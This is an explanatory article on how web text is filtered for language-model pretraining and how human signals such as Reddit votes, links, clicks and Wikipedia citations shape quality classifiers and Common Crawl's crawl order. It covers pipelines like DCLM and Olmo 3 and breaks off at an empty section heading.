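# Human quality signals in AI training data: how they are used, how AI weakens them, and what can replace them

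## How web text is filtered for training, and what links, votes, clicks and citations add

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a large language model adjusts its parameters to better predict each next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text called the pretraining corpus. Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection, was trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Few sources other than the web can supply that much text, and most open corpora take their web text from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that has saved pages since 2008.

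Much of the archive is unsuitable for training because it consists of login screens, error messages, spam and duplicates. Nobody can read billions of pages to find the rest, so corpus builders rely on quality signals, which are measurable features they take as evidence that a text is worth training on. Some of the oldest signals record human judgement. People link to a page, vote for an answer, click on a search result or cite a paper for their own reasons, and filters can later use those choices to select text.

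### One page's way through the pipeline

Suppose an amateur beekeeper publishes a page explaining how to move a hive without losing the bees. First, a crawler, a program that fetches pages and collects the links on them, has to fetch it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts Common Crawl's archive at around 250 billion pages in late 2023, with three to five billion more added each month. That is still only part of the web, and a small personal site may have a few of its pages in the archive, or none.

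If the crawler fetches the page, it saves the raw HTML, which mixes the beekeeper's text with menus, adverts and cookie notices. An extraction program removes these. A language filter then estimates the probability that the text is in English, or whichever language the builder wants. According to the survey, the C4 corpus required a probability of 0.99, while the later Dolma corpus required only 0.5 and still lost 61.7% of its web pages at this step.

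The next step applies hand-written rules about the surface of the text. Typical rules drop a page if it has fewer than 50 words or if a single repeated line makes up more than 30% of it. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) looked for such rules systematically, computing over 50 statistics on a better and a worse collection of web text and setting thresholds where the two diverged. One rule drops any page on which 12% or fewer of the lines end in punctuation, which removed about a tenth of the tokens. If the beekeeper wrote the instructions as a bare list without full stops, this rule drops the page, however good the advice. Such rules take little compute but are crude, and builders accept the losses as long as enough text remains.

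The pipeline then removes duplicates, because repeated text wastes computation and models are more likely to memorise it word for word. To find exact copies, it computes a hash, a short fingerprint, for every document and keeps one document per hash. Near-copies, such as the same article under two different site headers, need a looser method, usually MinHash. It breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words, hashes the runs many times, and keeps only the smallest values. Documents that share enough of these values count as duplicates. Removing duplicates also loses a little information about quality, because text that many sites have copied tends to be somewhat better than text that nobody copied. *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, acknowledges this loss but still removes duplicates.

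A small model called a quality classifier then scores each remaining document, and the builder keeps those that score above a threshold. Olmo 3 uses a more elaborate method, which sorts the pages into 24 topics, divides each topic into 20 tiers by score, and draws more heavily on the upper tiers, repeating some of their pages. The table shows Olmo 3's web documents at each stage from the raw pool to the training mix.

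| Stage in *Olmo 3* | Documents left | Share of raw pool |
|---|---|---|
| Text from 104 Common Crawl snapshots | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| After language filter and surface rules | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
| After removal of exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| After removal of near-copies | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| After removal of repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |
| In the training mix | 3.15 billion | 1.2% |

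Keeping about 1% of the raw pool is normal. DCLM-Baseline, an influential open corpus from 2024, keeps roughly 1 to 2%. These rates exaggerate how strict the selection is, because crawlers return to the same pages year after year and fill the pool with copies. In *CuraWeb* (2026), a corpus drawn from twelve years of Common Crawl, removing exact copies alone cut 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. If Olmo 3's raw pool held the same proportion of copies, its 1.2% would be between 5 and 6% of the distinct pages. This is a rough guess, since the two pools differ.

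The surface rules do seem to improve training data. *FLUX* (2026) compares models of 530 million parameters, each trained on 10.6 billion tokens. When the text was filtered only by language and a blocklist of web addresses, 42.4 billion tokens remained after duplicates were removed, and the model scored 41.76 on an aggregate of benchmarks. The DCLM and FineWeb rules each cut the pool to under 25 billion tokens, and the score rose to 44.40 with DCLM's rules and 44.31 with FineWeb's. FLUX's own, gentler rules kept about a tenth more text than either and led to a higher score than both, so the older rules must be discarding some useful pages.

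The last cut in the table has a different cause. Olmo 3 had a budget of about six trillion tokens, and its builders used part of it to repeat high-scoring pages instead of including every remaining page once. At this stage a decent page can be dropped because other pages scored higher, so it matters where the score comes from.

### How a quality classifier scores a page

*The Data-Quality Illusion* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method, classifier-based quality filtering. The dataset builder collects a reference set of texts they label good, such as Wikipedia articles or forum answers, and a random sample of the web. A small model learns to tell the two apart, then scores every page from 0 to 1, and the builder keeps the top-scoring fraction. The model has to be small because it must process billions of documents. A common choice is fastText, which uses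 the words and short word sequences on a page and cannot check whether the page's claims are true.

For an ideal classifier that has learned from equal numbers of both piles, the score of a page x is

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x))

where p_good(x) is the probability of drawing such a page from the reference distribution and p_web(x) the probability of drawing it from the web at large. Dividing top and bottom by p_web(x) gives s = r / (r + 1), with r the ratio p_good(x) / p_web(x). Only the ratio matters for the ranking.

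Suppose the reference set consists of patient explanations for beginners, and take three kinds of page with invented probabilities.

| Kind of page | p_good | p_web | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beekeeper's explanation | 0.002 | 0.0005 | 0.80 |
| Help page on resetting a password | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.40 |
| Logic puzzle solved in dialogue | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.91 |

The help page is three times as typical of the reference set as the beekeeper's page, but it scores half as high because the web is full of help pages. The logic puzzle hardly occurs in the reference set, but it scores highest because it is even rarer on the web. Ranking by p_good alone would reverse the order of the three. A page can therefore score high for being unlike the web as well as for being like the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues derive this trade-off from the formula and doubt that the result should be called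 quality.

The formula also means that a page's score can fall even if the page doesn't change. If pages like the beekeeper's become more common on the web, so that p_web for that kind of page rises from 0.0005 to 0.002, a classifier trained on a fresh web sample will score the page 0.50, down from 0.80 with the old classifier.

The threshold can be random instead of fixed. For GPT-3's corpus, OpenAI compared each page's score with a random draw, so most of the surviving pages scored high but some low-scoring ones were kept. Albalak and colleagues explain in their survey that filters allow this because no reference set contains examples of everything good. They also note that several well-regarded corpora of the time, including RefinedWeb and Dolma, used no quality classifier.

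### What links, votes, clicks and citations add

Builders who use a classifier have to choose a reference set. Albalak and colleagues report that "high-quality" commonly means text that people are known to have written and have probably edited. A classifier that uses only the words can at best estimate whether a text was produced that way. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) observes that the usual filters, both rules and classifiers, use only the text and ignore how a page or its site connects to the rest of the web.

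Fluency, punctuation and similarity to the reference set don't show whether the beekeeper's instructions for moving a hive work. Two sets of instructions can match on all three even if following one of them would lose the bees. A reader who has tried the method knows whether it works, so if that reader links to the page from a beekeeping club's site, the link adds information that the page itself doesn't contain.

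Four such traces matter most for training corpora. A link is an editorial decision, because somebody changed their own page to send readers elsewhere, at some small risk to their reputation. A vote, such as an upvote on the forum site Reddit, takes a second and an account, and usually follows some reading, though perhaps only of the headline. Clicks take even less effort and are far more numerous. They record which result a searcher picked from a list, which is evidence about the title and snippet at least as much as about the page itself. Citations take the most effort, because a scholar or a Wikipedia editor has to find the source and connect it to a claim, and other people may check the connection.

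These acts were informative because each took a person some effort, if only a moment's attention, and because the person was not thinking about AI training. The signals were noisy from the start, since site owners traded links for search rankings and people bought votes long before language models mattered. But they were cheating for other reasons, and any effect on training data was mostly incidental. That has begun to change. Common Crawl (2026) describes search marketers who use its data to choose where to seek links, hoping that their sites will appear more often in training data and so in AI answers.

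### How a pipeline comes to depend on them

The simplest way to use human quality signals is to filter on them directly, keeping a page only if people linked to it, voted for it or cited it. OpenAI did this in 2019 to build WebText, the training corpus for GPT-2, from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). A direct filter is easy to spot in a pipeline. It covers little of the web because most pages never receive a vote.

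A signal can affect many more pages when it supplies the labels for a classifier. GPT-3's reference set included WebText, so the votes of Reddit users in effect helped to rate web pages that no Reddit user had ever seen. The positive examples for Olmo 3's classifier include answers from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, and instruction data written by GPT-4. A classifier trained on votes from 2019 can still rate pages from 2026, so a collapse in voting does it no harm until somebody needs new labels, although its standard for a good page becomes more outdated every year.

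Links also help determine which pages get crawled. Ostendorff, who works at the Common Crawl Foundation, explains that the crawler decides what to fetch next mainly by harmonic centrality, a score that is higher when fewer link hops separate a site from the rest of the web. Page-level scores would be finer but are impractical. When Patel (2020) asked about them in *page level webgraph? and opening BVgraph files*, a thread on Common Crawl's mailing list, Sebastian Nagel replied that a single monthly crawl contains links to about 50 billion different addresses, which would be hard to rank. Instead, the rank of a whole domain sets how many pages the crawler may take from it. A pipeline with no link filter in its code therefore still inherits a selection by links, possibly without its builder knowing, and no later step can recover a page the crawler never fetched.

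### How a signal can fail

A signal becomes rare when people stop doing what produces it. Clicks are the obvious case, because a searcher who gets an answer from an AI system has less reason to open a page. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) cites a drop from 27% to 11% in the share of Google searches that end in a click on the top result, as AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the results, spread. When people click, vote or link less, chance has a larger effect on each page's count, and more pages have no count at all.

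A signal becomes unrepresentative when it comes from different people or occasions than it used to. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) finds that natural-language questions are far more likely to bring up an AI answer than short keyword searches, and suggests that inexperienced searchers may therefore see more AI answers. If so, the remaining clicks come disproportionately from experienced searchers and keyword searches, and a page that serves beginners will look less useful than it is. The marketers' links are also unrepresentative because, although people still make them, they reflect a sales plan more than a reader's opinion.

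The third failure is that the signal stops coming from people. By May 2026, AI was writing as many online articles as humans, according to an analysis by the firm Graphite cited in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). The links in an AI-written article may not have been chosen by a person, and software can also vote and click.

Counting clicks, votes and links will show when they decline, but it can miss two other failures. The total can stay flat when who is voting changes, and automated links can push it up. A site's centrality may therefore rise even though fewer people than before have looked at the site and thought it worth recommending.

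## Finding the human signals inside a filtering pipeline

A fall in clicks or a flood of fake votes affects a corpus only if clicks or votes helped select its contents, which can be hard to tell from the paper describing it. The paper may mention the reference set in a single sentence, the language filter in a footnote and the voting threshold in an appendix. An auditor can go through the pipeline step by step and check whether a human signal is itself the filter, determines the reference set for a classifier, or influences which pages are crawled.

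The table applies this to eight well-known recipes, ordered by date. All except WebText and OpenWebText2 start from Common Crawl and so inherit its preference for well-linked sites. The last column therefore lists only what the filters add.

| Recipe | Rule | Human signal | How it enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebText, for GPT-2 (2019) | Take pages linked from Reddit with at least 3 karma | Votes | Direct filter |
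| CCNet (2019) | Rank pages by how well a model trained on Wikipedia predicts them, then split them into thirds | Wikipedia's editing | Reference set |
| GPT-3's filter (2020) | Score pages by likeness to WebText, Wikipedia and books; keep high scorers more often | Votes, editing | Reference set |
| OpenWebText2 (2021) | Take pages whose Reddit posts total at least 3 karma | Votes | Direct filter |
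| LLaMA's filter (2023) | Apply CCNet, then select pages that resemble those cited by Wikipedia | Citations, editing | Reference set |
| DCLM (2024) | Keep the tenth of pages most like OpenHermes 2.5 and top answers from ELI5 | Votes | Reference set |
| FineWeb-Edu (2024) | Select pages that a small model, trained on a language model's ratings, scores as educational | None in the recipe | Only through the rating model |
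| Olmo 3 (2025) | Score pages by likeness to ELI5 and three sets of chat data; repeat the top scorers | Votes | Reference set |

### Votes as the filter

Radford, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that much of Common Crawl was unintelligible and that sorting a full crawl by hand would have cost far too much. OpenAI turned instead to Reddit, whose users had already done some sorting for free. The 3-karma rule yielded 45 million links. The version that trained GPT-2 stops at December 2017 and holds slightly over 8 million documents after cleaning. It excludes all Wikipedia pages because other datasets, including test sets, draw on them. Radford and colleagues took karma only as a hint that other users had found a link "interesting, educational, or just funny".

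OpenWebText2, a later public counterpart to WebText that forms part of *The Pile* (2021), has a slightly different rule. Its builders collected Reddit posts up to April 2020, added up the scores of all posts that linked to the same address, and dropped every address with a total below 3. A page that three people each posted with a score of 1 therefore passes, although no single post reached the threshold. The dataset has 17.1 million documents, about twice as many as WebText. Researchers often use one of the public imitations in place of WebText, so an audit should record which version a pipeline used.

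An audit that covers only a corpus's web pages can miss direct filters in its other sections. Dolma used no quality classifier on its web pages, but it did filter its Reddit posts and comments using human signals. *Dolma* (2024) reports dropping comments with fewer than 3 votes, partly because low-scoring comments tend to be deep in a thread or provoke emotional arguments. It also reports dropping anything that moderators had removed or authors had deleted, and everything from 26,123 banned or adult forums. A moderator's removal is also a human judgement, and a more deliberate one than a vote.

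### Wikipedia, books and cited pages as reference sets

*CCNet* (2019) describes a pipeline that scores text by perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts it. The model here is a very simple one that estimates each token from the four before it. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | previous four tokens) )

Because the model learned from Wikipedia, text that reads like Wikipedia gets a low perplexity. CCNet then sorts each language's pages into three equal parts, called head, middle and tail, and lets users choose which to keep. The only human judgement in this score is what Wikipedia's editors accept as encyclopedic prose. The beekeeper's chatty instructions for moving a hive could easily score worse than a dull catalogue entry.

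GPT-3's filter mixes several sources. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) lists WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of web books as the positive examples, with unfiltered Common Crawl as the negative ones. A page with score s survives if a random draw from a Pareto distribution, which produces mostly small numbers and a few large ones, exceeds 1 − s. With OpenAI's setting of α = 9, and the version of the distribution in its code, the chance of survival is

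P(keep) = (2 − s)^(−9)

A page with a score of 1 is always kept. At 0.9 the chance is 42%, at 0.5 it is 2.6%, and at 0 it is about 0.2%. OpenAI chose α to match the distribution of scores that the classifier gave to WebText. Reddit votes therefore influenced the filter twice, through the reference set and through α, which controls how strict the filter is.

Outsiders can partly check such a filter if the description is good enough. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilt GPT-3's classifier from its published description. The positive examples were 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a books collection and OpenWebText, an open copy of WebText, and the negative examples were 240 million words from a 2019 web crawl. On new text, the copy distinguished reference texts from web pages with 91.7% accuracy. It had therefore learned to separate the two kinds of text, but this result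 doesn't show that it would keep the same pages as OpenAI's original.

Meta used Wikipedia differently for LLaMA. According to *Dolma*, Meta ran CCNet and then a linear classifier that looks for pages resembling Wikipedia's references. The positive examples are the outside pages that Wikipedia's editors cited, which may be news reports or government documents and need not read like an encyclopedia. *AboutMe* (2024) allows a comparison between this kind of filter and one that looks for text resembling Wikipedia itself. It rebuilt several of these filters with the same type of classifier and the same negative examples, changing only the positive ones: GPT-3's mix, OpenWebText, Wikipedia, or up to 300 million tokens of pages that English Wikipedia cites. Any difference in how two of these filters score a page therefore comes from their positive examples.

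Wikipedia can influence even a rule-based pipeline. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) relies on rules and deduplication, but its language filter is a small model trained on Wikipedia. The effect is probably minor for standard English and larger for dialects that Wikipedia seldom uses.

### DCLM from vote to corpus

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives enough detail to follow a vote through to the final corpus. The team started with Common Crawl's archive up to the end of 2022, about 200 billion documents, and left out later crawls to avoid large amounts of AI-generated text. After they applied the surface rules and removed duplicates, they used a fastText classifier to make the final selection.

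The classifier learned from 400,000 texts, half of them positive. 100,000 of the positive texts come from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written largely by GPT-4, and the other 100,000 come from the ELI5 forum. A forum thread qualifies if the post has a score of at least 0, the best answer has a score of at least 5 and there are at least 3 comments. The pipeline joins the post to its highest-scoring answer, or to the longest one if several tie. The 200,000 negative texts are random documents from an earlier version of the same web pool.

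Suppose a thread asks why bees dance, and its three answers score 41, 12 and 3. The pipeline uses the first answer as part of a positive example and discards the other two. If the best answer had scored only 4, the pipeline would have discarded the whole thread.

During training, the classifier learns a number for each word and each pair of neighbouring words. The number rises if the word or pair is more common in the positive texts than in the negative ones. For a page with n such items, whose numbers are c₁ to cₙ, the score s follows from their average:

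log( s / (1 − s) ) = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ) / n

Suppose ELI5's voters like analogies, so "imagine" and "think of" are common in winning answers. The beekeeper's page also uses these phrases, and its average is 0.4, which gives it a score of 0.60. If the voters preferred terse answers, the same phrases would count for less, and the page's average might be 0.2 and its score 0.55. DCLM keeps the top 10% of pages, whatever their scores. If the cutoff were 0.58 in both cases, DCLM would keep the page when voters like analogies but replace it with another when they prefer terse answers.

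The words in this example are made up, but the real ones are similar. *Predictive Data Selection* (Shum, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists words that DCLM's classifier rewards, among them "ELI5", "Edit:" and "assistant." Redditors write "Edit:" when they change a post, and "assistant." presumably comes from the instructions that open many chatbot conversations. Neither has much to do with whether an explanation is correct. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) also describes the positive set as mostly instructions and question-and-answer text, with little that resembles an encyclopedia or a book.

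The choice of forum probably affects this selection more than the votes on answers within it. The classifier compares ELI5 threads and GPT-4's prose with ordinary web pages. Its negative examples don't include the losing answers, so it never compares a good answer with a bad one to the same question. A builder could easily test how much the votes matter by retraining the classifier with a random answer from each thread, scoring the pool again and counting how many pages move in or out of the top tenth. If few do, the pipeline depends on people writing explanations on ELI5, and hardly at all on karma. A collapse in voting would then do little damage, but the damage would be serious if people stopped writing there or let a chatbot write for them.

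Other builders have since reused the classifier or its ingredients. *GneissWeb* (2025) applies DCLM's classifier unchanged, alongside a second one trained on synthetic text and on documents that a language model had rated as educational. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) tried DCLM's two sources of positive examples. In 2026, Ostendorff used DCLM's classifier as one of ten to score web pages. One batch of votes from a single forum has therefore influenced filtering well beyond the corpus it was first used to select.

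*Olmo 3* keeps OpenHermes 2.5 and ELI5 as positive examples and adds UltraChat, a set of synthetic dialogues, and WildChat, a set of conversations between real users and ChatGPT. It cites a 2019 dataset for ELI5 and gives no karma threshold when describing the classifier, so an auditor shouldn't assume that DCLM's thresholds apply. The classifier's scores determine how many times each page is repeated. In one example, the lowest-scoring 40% of pages are dropped and the top 5% appear seven times each.

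DCLM also affects Olmo 3 in a less obvious way. The builders had to decide how much of the corpus each of their 24 topics should fill. Their own web pool wasn't finished, so they first worked out the proportions on DCLM-Baseline and expected them to carry over. The proportions therefore come from experiments on text that DCLM's classifier had already selected. Web pages make up 76% of the final mix, and the remaining sources need a separate audit. The mathematical web pages, for instance, had to score at least 3 with a different classifier.

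### Signals inherited from another model

A recipe that uses no votes, links or citations still has a second-order dependence on them if it uses a model whose training text they helped to select. FineWeb-Edu is the best-known candidate. A language model rated a sample of pages for educational value, and a small model learned to imitate the ratings. Human signals may have helped filter the rating model's own pretraining corpus.

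The chain is easiest to see in a model whose history is public, such as Olmo 3. ELI5 voters chose some of the answers used to train a classifier, which then decided which pages Olmo 3 learned from and how many times. Suppose a builder now asks Olmo 3 to rate new web pages and trains another small model on the ratings to filter a new corpus. The builder could truthfully write that the new corpus uses no votes, even though votes helped select the data that trained Olmo 3.

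Shum and colleagues provide a real case. Their method, PreSelect, takes six models from the Llama 1 and 2 families and ranks them by their benchmark results. It then measures how well each model predicts a given page. The page's score is the share of model pairs in which the model with the better benchmark results also predicts the page better:

S = correctly ordered pairs / (N(N − 1)/2)

With N = 6 there are 15 pairs, so a page scores 0.8 if 12 of them are in the right order. The method computes this score for 900,000 pages and trains a fastText classifier on about 200,000 of the highest-scoring pages and as many of the lowest-scoring.

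Shum and colleagues write that their method "bypasses strong human heuristics". This is mostly true if we ignore indirect influences. But the Llama 1 models were trained partly on web pages that Meta had selected for their resemblance to Wikipedia's references, so citations helped shape the models that now judge the pages. Links also affect which pages are judged. The 900,000 pages are 300 from each of the 3,000 most frequent domains in the pool, and the number of pages Common Crawl fetches from a domain depends on the domain's centrality in the web's link graph.

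Sometimes the original quality signal passes through several models before it is used to filter pages. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) describes a Turkish corpus for which a language model rated about 6,000 documents from 0 to 5. A mid-sized model trained on these ratings could process only about 97 documents per second, so the team trained a fastText classifier on some 480,000 of the mid-sized model's decisions to keep or discard a document. The classifier agreed with the mid-sized model on 94.4% of a new batch and ran about 90 times as fast. But the 94.4% measures only agreement between these two models, so any bias in the original ratings can pass to both without lowering that figure.

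It is unclear how much second-order dependence matters in practice. A large model has learned from plenty of text that no voter ever liked, and a prompt that asks for educational value probably shifts its ratings away from what Reddit's users enjoyed. But if earlier filters removed nearly all writing of some kind, the model had little chance to learn what good writing of that kind looks like. Shum and colleagues found that the success of a selection can depend on which models are used. When they used models from several families, the selected data was no better than a random sample. They attribute this to noisy benchmark results, so the finding doesn't isolate the effect of the models' training data. A cleaner experiment would train two rating models that differ only in how their pretraining text was filtered, and compare their ratings.

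### What outsiders can establish about closed models

The human signals behind most commercial models can be traced only a short way. Li and colleagues noted in 2024 that the developers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma had published the weights but not the training sets, and had described the data coarsely if at all. In one of their own experiments, Li and colleagues asked a Mistral model whether documents were suitable for pretraining, but without its training data they could not trace which human signals lay behind its answers.

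Older papers show that OpenAI used Reddit votes for GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that Meta used Wikipedia's citations for the first LLaMA. It's plausible that both companies kept these signals or models derived from them, but the papers don't confirm it. A developer's statement that it used Common Crawl is more informative, because the way the crawler works makes its data depend on links. Getting a model to recite a page can show that the page was in the training data, but not which filter let it in.

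Partial disclosure also leaves gaps. *The FineWeb Datasets* reports that DeepMind used Google's SafeSearch to remove explicit pages from Gopher's web corpus, but the name alone doesn't show whether user reports helped train SafeSearch. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a quality classifier and a fastText version trained on the same labels, so an auditor would have to find out who or what assigned those labels. If the auditor can't establish whether a filter relies on human signals, the audit should record "unknown", because recording "none" requires evidence.

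### Questions for a dataset paper

- Which crawls or sites does the text come from, up to what date, and how did the crawler choose its pages?
- For each source separately, does any rule use votes, links, clicks, citations or moderators' decisions? What is the threshold, and does it apply to a single post or to a total?
- What are the positive examples for each classifier, in what proportions, from which years, and who or what wrote them?
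- What are the negative examples, and which filters had they already passed?
- Which other models took part, including language filters and rating models, and what selected their training text?
- Does the score set a fixed cut-off, a chance of survival or a number of repetitions, and on which data did the builders tune that setting?
- Can an outsider get the reference set, retrain the classifier without the human signal and count how many pages change sides?

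## Links: what they select, and where AI-generated text has spread

Common Crawl's preference for well-linked sites helps only if those sites hold better training text. People do link to pages they found useful, but they also link to web hosts, login services and whoever designed their site. Most experiments so far suggest that links are a weak guide to how useful a text is for training. However, AI-generated text is much more common on poorly linked sites, so links do help indicate whether a person wrote the text.

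### PageRank and harmonic centrality

A centrality score measures how well linked a site is. PageRank, the measure that made Google's early search results good, imagines a surfer who clicks on links at random forever. A site's score is the share of time the surfer spends there. Common Crawl's *cc webgraph statistics* gives the basic formula for a site v as

PR(v) = sum of PR(u) / L(u), over all sites u that link to v

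where L(u) is the number of sites that u links to. Each site thus divides its own score equally among the sites it links to.

Harmonic centrality ignores scores and looks only at distances. If d(u, v) is the smallest number of clicks that lead from u to v, then

H(v) = sum of 1 / d(u, v), over all other sites u

A site one click away adds 1, a site two clicks away adds 1/2, and a site with no path to v adds nothing.

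Take a web of four sites: an encyclopedia, a newspaper, a beekeeping club and the beekeeper from the earlier examples.

| Site | Links to | PageRank | Harmonic centrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia | Newspaper | 2/7 | 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.50 |
| Newspaper | Encyclopedia, club | 2/7 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 |
| Club | Encyclopedia, beekeeper | 2/7 | 1 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.50 |
| Beekeeper | Club | 1/7 | 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 1.83 |

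The newspaper and the beekeeper each have one incoming link. The newspaper has twice the PageRank because the encyclopedia links to no other site and passes on its whole score, while the club splits its score between two links. Harmonic centrality gives the two sites the same score because each can be reached from one site in one click, from another in two and from a third in three.

In practice, the surfer follows a link with a probability of 0.85 and otherwise jumps to a random site. This keeps the surfer from getting stuck and changes the four shares in the example only slightly, to 28%, 27%, 29% and 16%. But it also gives every site, however worthless, a small score to pass on, which spammers can exploit. If the web has 100 million sites and a spammer adds 10,000 more, all linking only to the same target, the random jumps alone give the target about 1,275 times the average site's PageRank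 (0.85 × 0.15 × 10,000). The target's harmonic centrality rises by only 10,000, whereas a site that half the web can reach in four clicks scores at least 12.5 million.

Common Crawl also says that PageRank is open to this kind of link farming and that harmonic centrality is harder to game. Harmonic centrality can still be gamed, though. If half the web can reach a newspaper in three clicks, it can reach anything the newspaper links to in four. A single link from that newspaper would therefore raise the score of the spammer's target far more than the 10,000 junk sites would, and the formula treats the link the same whether the newspaper's editor chose it or sold it.

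*BUbiNG* (2016), which describes a web crawler, lists the top ten hosts of three crawls by incoming links, PageRank and harmonic centrality. Almost all the leaders by incoming links were spam or service sites, as were most of the leaders by PageRank, while the leaders by harmonic centrality tended to be sites that people would want to read. *Axioms for Centrality* (2013), by Boldi and Vigna, tested the measures as search engines, ranking pages by score and comparing the rankings with known judgements of relevance. Harmonic centrality did best overall. Both results concern what people searching the web want to find, which may not be what a language model learns most from.

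### How Common Crawl decides what to fetch

Common Crawl (2017) built its own web graph for the first time, using three monthly crawls. The graph had 385 million hosts and 2.5 billion links. Common Crawl used it to rank hosts, partly to expand the crawl frontier, the stock of known addresses that the crawler has yet to visit. In a later blog post for search marketers, Common Crawl explains that its crawler visits sites with higher harmonic centrality more often, so these sites appear in more of the monthly archives.

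More crawler visits probably add less to a site's share of the training data than the marketers hope, because a page that appears in twelve archives usually counts only once after deduplication. A central site gains more if the crawler collects more of its different pages.

Common Crawl warns that highly ranked domains tend to be underrepresented in its data, because its crawler avoids overloading servers and obeys robots.txt, the file where site owners list what crawlers should not visit.

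Ostendorff checked whether the resulting coverage favours the pages that training filters keep. For 5.65 million hosts in a crawl from early 2024, the study compares the share of known pages that the crawler fetched with the share of fetched pages that passed GneissWeb's quality filter. The two were practically unrelated, with a correlation of −0.08. If the unfetched pages of a host are as good as the fetched ones, the crawl missed about 58 million pages that would have passed. About 62% of these were on just 369,534 hosts, and 23% were on sites ending in .uk. Among the hosts that a keyword search could classify, news publishers and scholarly repositories stood out. Ostendorff doesn't regard this as a fault, because Common Crawl set out to sample the web broadly for many kinds of users. But a builder would be wrong to treat the archive as a neutral sample or as one that already leans towards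 good text.

### Well-linked pages as training text

DCLM tested links as a filter by sorting pages into fifths by PageRank and training a model on each fifth. It compared the models on CORE, an average over 22 tasks on which 0 means guessing and 100 means perfect. The five models scored between 26.1 and 27.3, with the best-linked fifth at the bottom of the range, and a model trained on a random sample scored 27.8. The gap between 27.3 and 27.8 may well be chance, since a baseline without any such filter scored 27.5 in the same series of experiments. The classifier that DCLM adopted reached 30.2, so the setup could detect a useful filter.

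In *CRAW4LLM*, Yu, Liu and Xiong (2025) studied crawling rather than filtering. They simulated crawlers on ClueWeb22, a commercial search engine's snapshot of 900 million English pages and the links between them. Each crawler started from 10,000 random pages and collected 20 million. One prioritised pages with the most incoming links, one chose pages at random, and one fetched every newly discovered page, scored it with DCLM's classifier and continued from the highest scorers. They then trained a 411-million-parameter model on each collection. As an upper bound, they trained another on pages drawn from the tenth of the snapshot that the same classifier rated highest.

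| Crawler | CORE | Share of upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Most incoming links first | 15.6 | 69.5% |
| Random order | 17.5 | 78.1% |
| Highest classifier score first | 21.3 | 95.3% |
| Upper bound, no crawling | 22.4 | 100% |

Crawling well-linked pages first worked worse than crawling at random. The gap shrank when the crawlers could fetch twice as much and the classifier then kept the better half. In that setup, the link-based crawler reached 83.3% of the upper bound and the random one 87.7%. A strict filter later in the pipeline can therefore partly make up for a poor crawl order if the crawl is large enough.

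The simulation doesn't quite match Common Crawl's practice. Yu and colleagues ranked pages by their number of incoming links, which closely tracks PageRank, while Common Crawl ranks hosts by harmonic centrality. According to *BUbiNG*, counting incoming links puts spam and service sites at the top, so harmonic centrality might have done better in the simulation too. Links did help the classifier-led crawler find good pages without searching the whole snapshot, because high-scoring pages tended to link to other high-scoring pages, and the effect was still visible two links away. Knowing which pages link to a page may therefore be useful even if counting them isn't.

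### The effect of language, and what three pages per host reveal

Ostendorff tested harmonic centrality on 3 million pages from 532,628 hosts, using ten classifiers to score the pages. The simulated crawler could fetch only a tenth of the pages. Visiting hosts in order of centrality found between 0.7 and 1.8 times as many high-scoring pages as visiting them in random order, depending on the classifier. An ideal order, which would require knowing every host's quality in advance, found 4 to 8 times as many. Centrality also narrowed the crawl from 422 top-level domains (endings such as .com or .uk) to 223.

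The range is wide partly because the classifiers rate the same pages so differently. Across 462,494 documents, scores from DCLM's classifier and a quality classifier from Nvidia's Nemotron family had a correlation of −0.46. Centrality did worse than chance when measured against DCLM's classifier and better than chance when measured against the Nemotron one.

Language accounts for some of this. DCLM's classifier was trained on English text and gives inflated scores to non-English hosts, whose median score was 0.29, compared with 0.0005 for English hosts. Across all hosts, its scores fell slightly as centrality rose (correlation −0.083), but the correlation was +0.064 among English hosts and +0.017 among non-English hosts. The overall correlation is negative only because the non-English hosts, with their inflated scores, tend to be less central. The correlations within one language are therefore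 the relevant ones for builders who filter by language first, as most do. For English, these were positive with all ten classifiers, but even the highest, +0.237 for a small classifier that imitates FineWeb-Edu's ratings, is noticeable yet far too weak to filter on.

Ostendorff suggests that the same confusion may explain Yu and colleagues' poor results. But it can't explain the results of their crawling experiment, because that experiment used only English pages.

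Differences between hosts accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in page scores, depending on the classifier, so a few pages can be used to judge a whole site. Ostendorff simulated a crawler that fetches three pages from each host, scores them and then spends the rest of its budget on the hosts whose samples scored best. On small budgets, this yielded up to 7.8 times as many high-scoring pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth. On larger budgets, it yielded 1.7 times as many. Setting each host's depth by its harmonic centrality, which is roughly what Common Crawl does, barely beat equal depth.

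These gains are in classifier scores, and Ostendorff trained no models on the selected pages. The simulation also used only pages that Common Crawl had already fetched, so it couldn't count the new sites a crawler would discover. A dull page full of links can be a good source of those. Letting a classifier steer the crawler is also risky. If it wrongly rejects a dialect or a region, those pages never reach the archive, and a better filter can't recover them later.

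### Mixing central and peripheral sites

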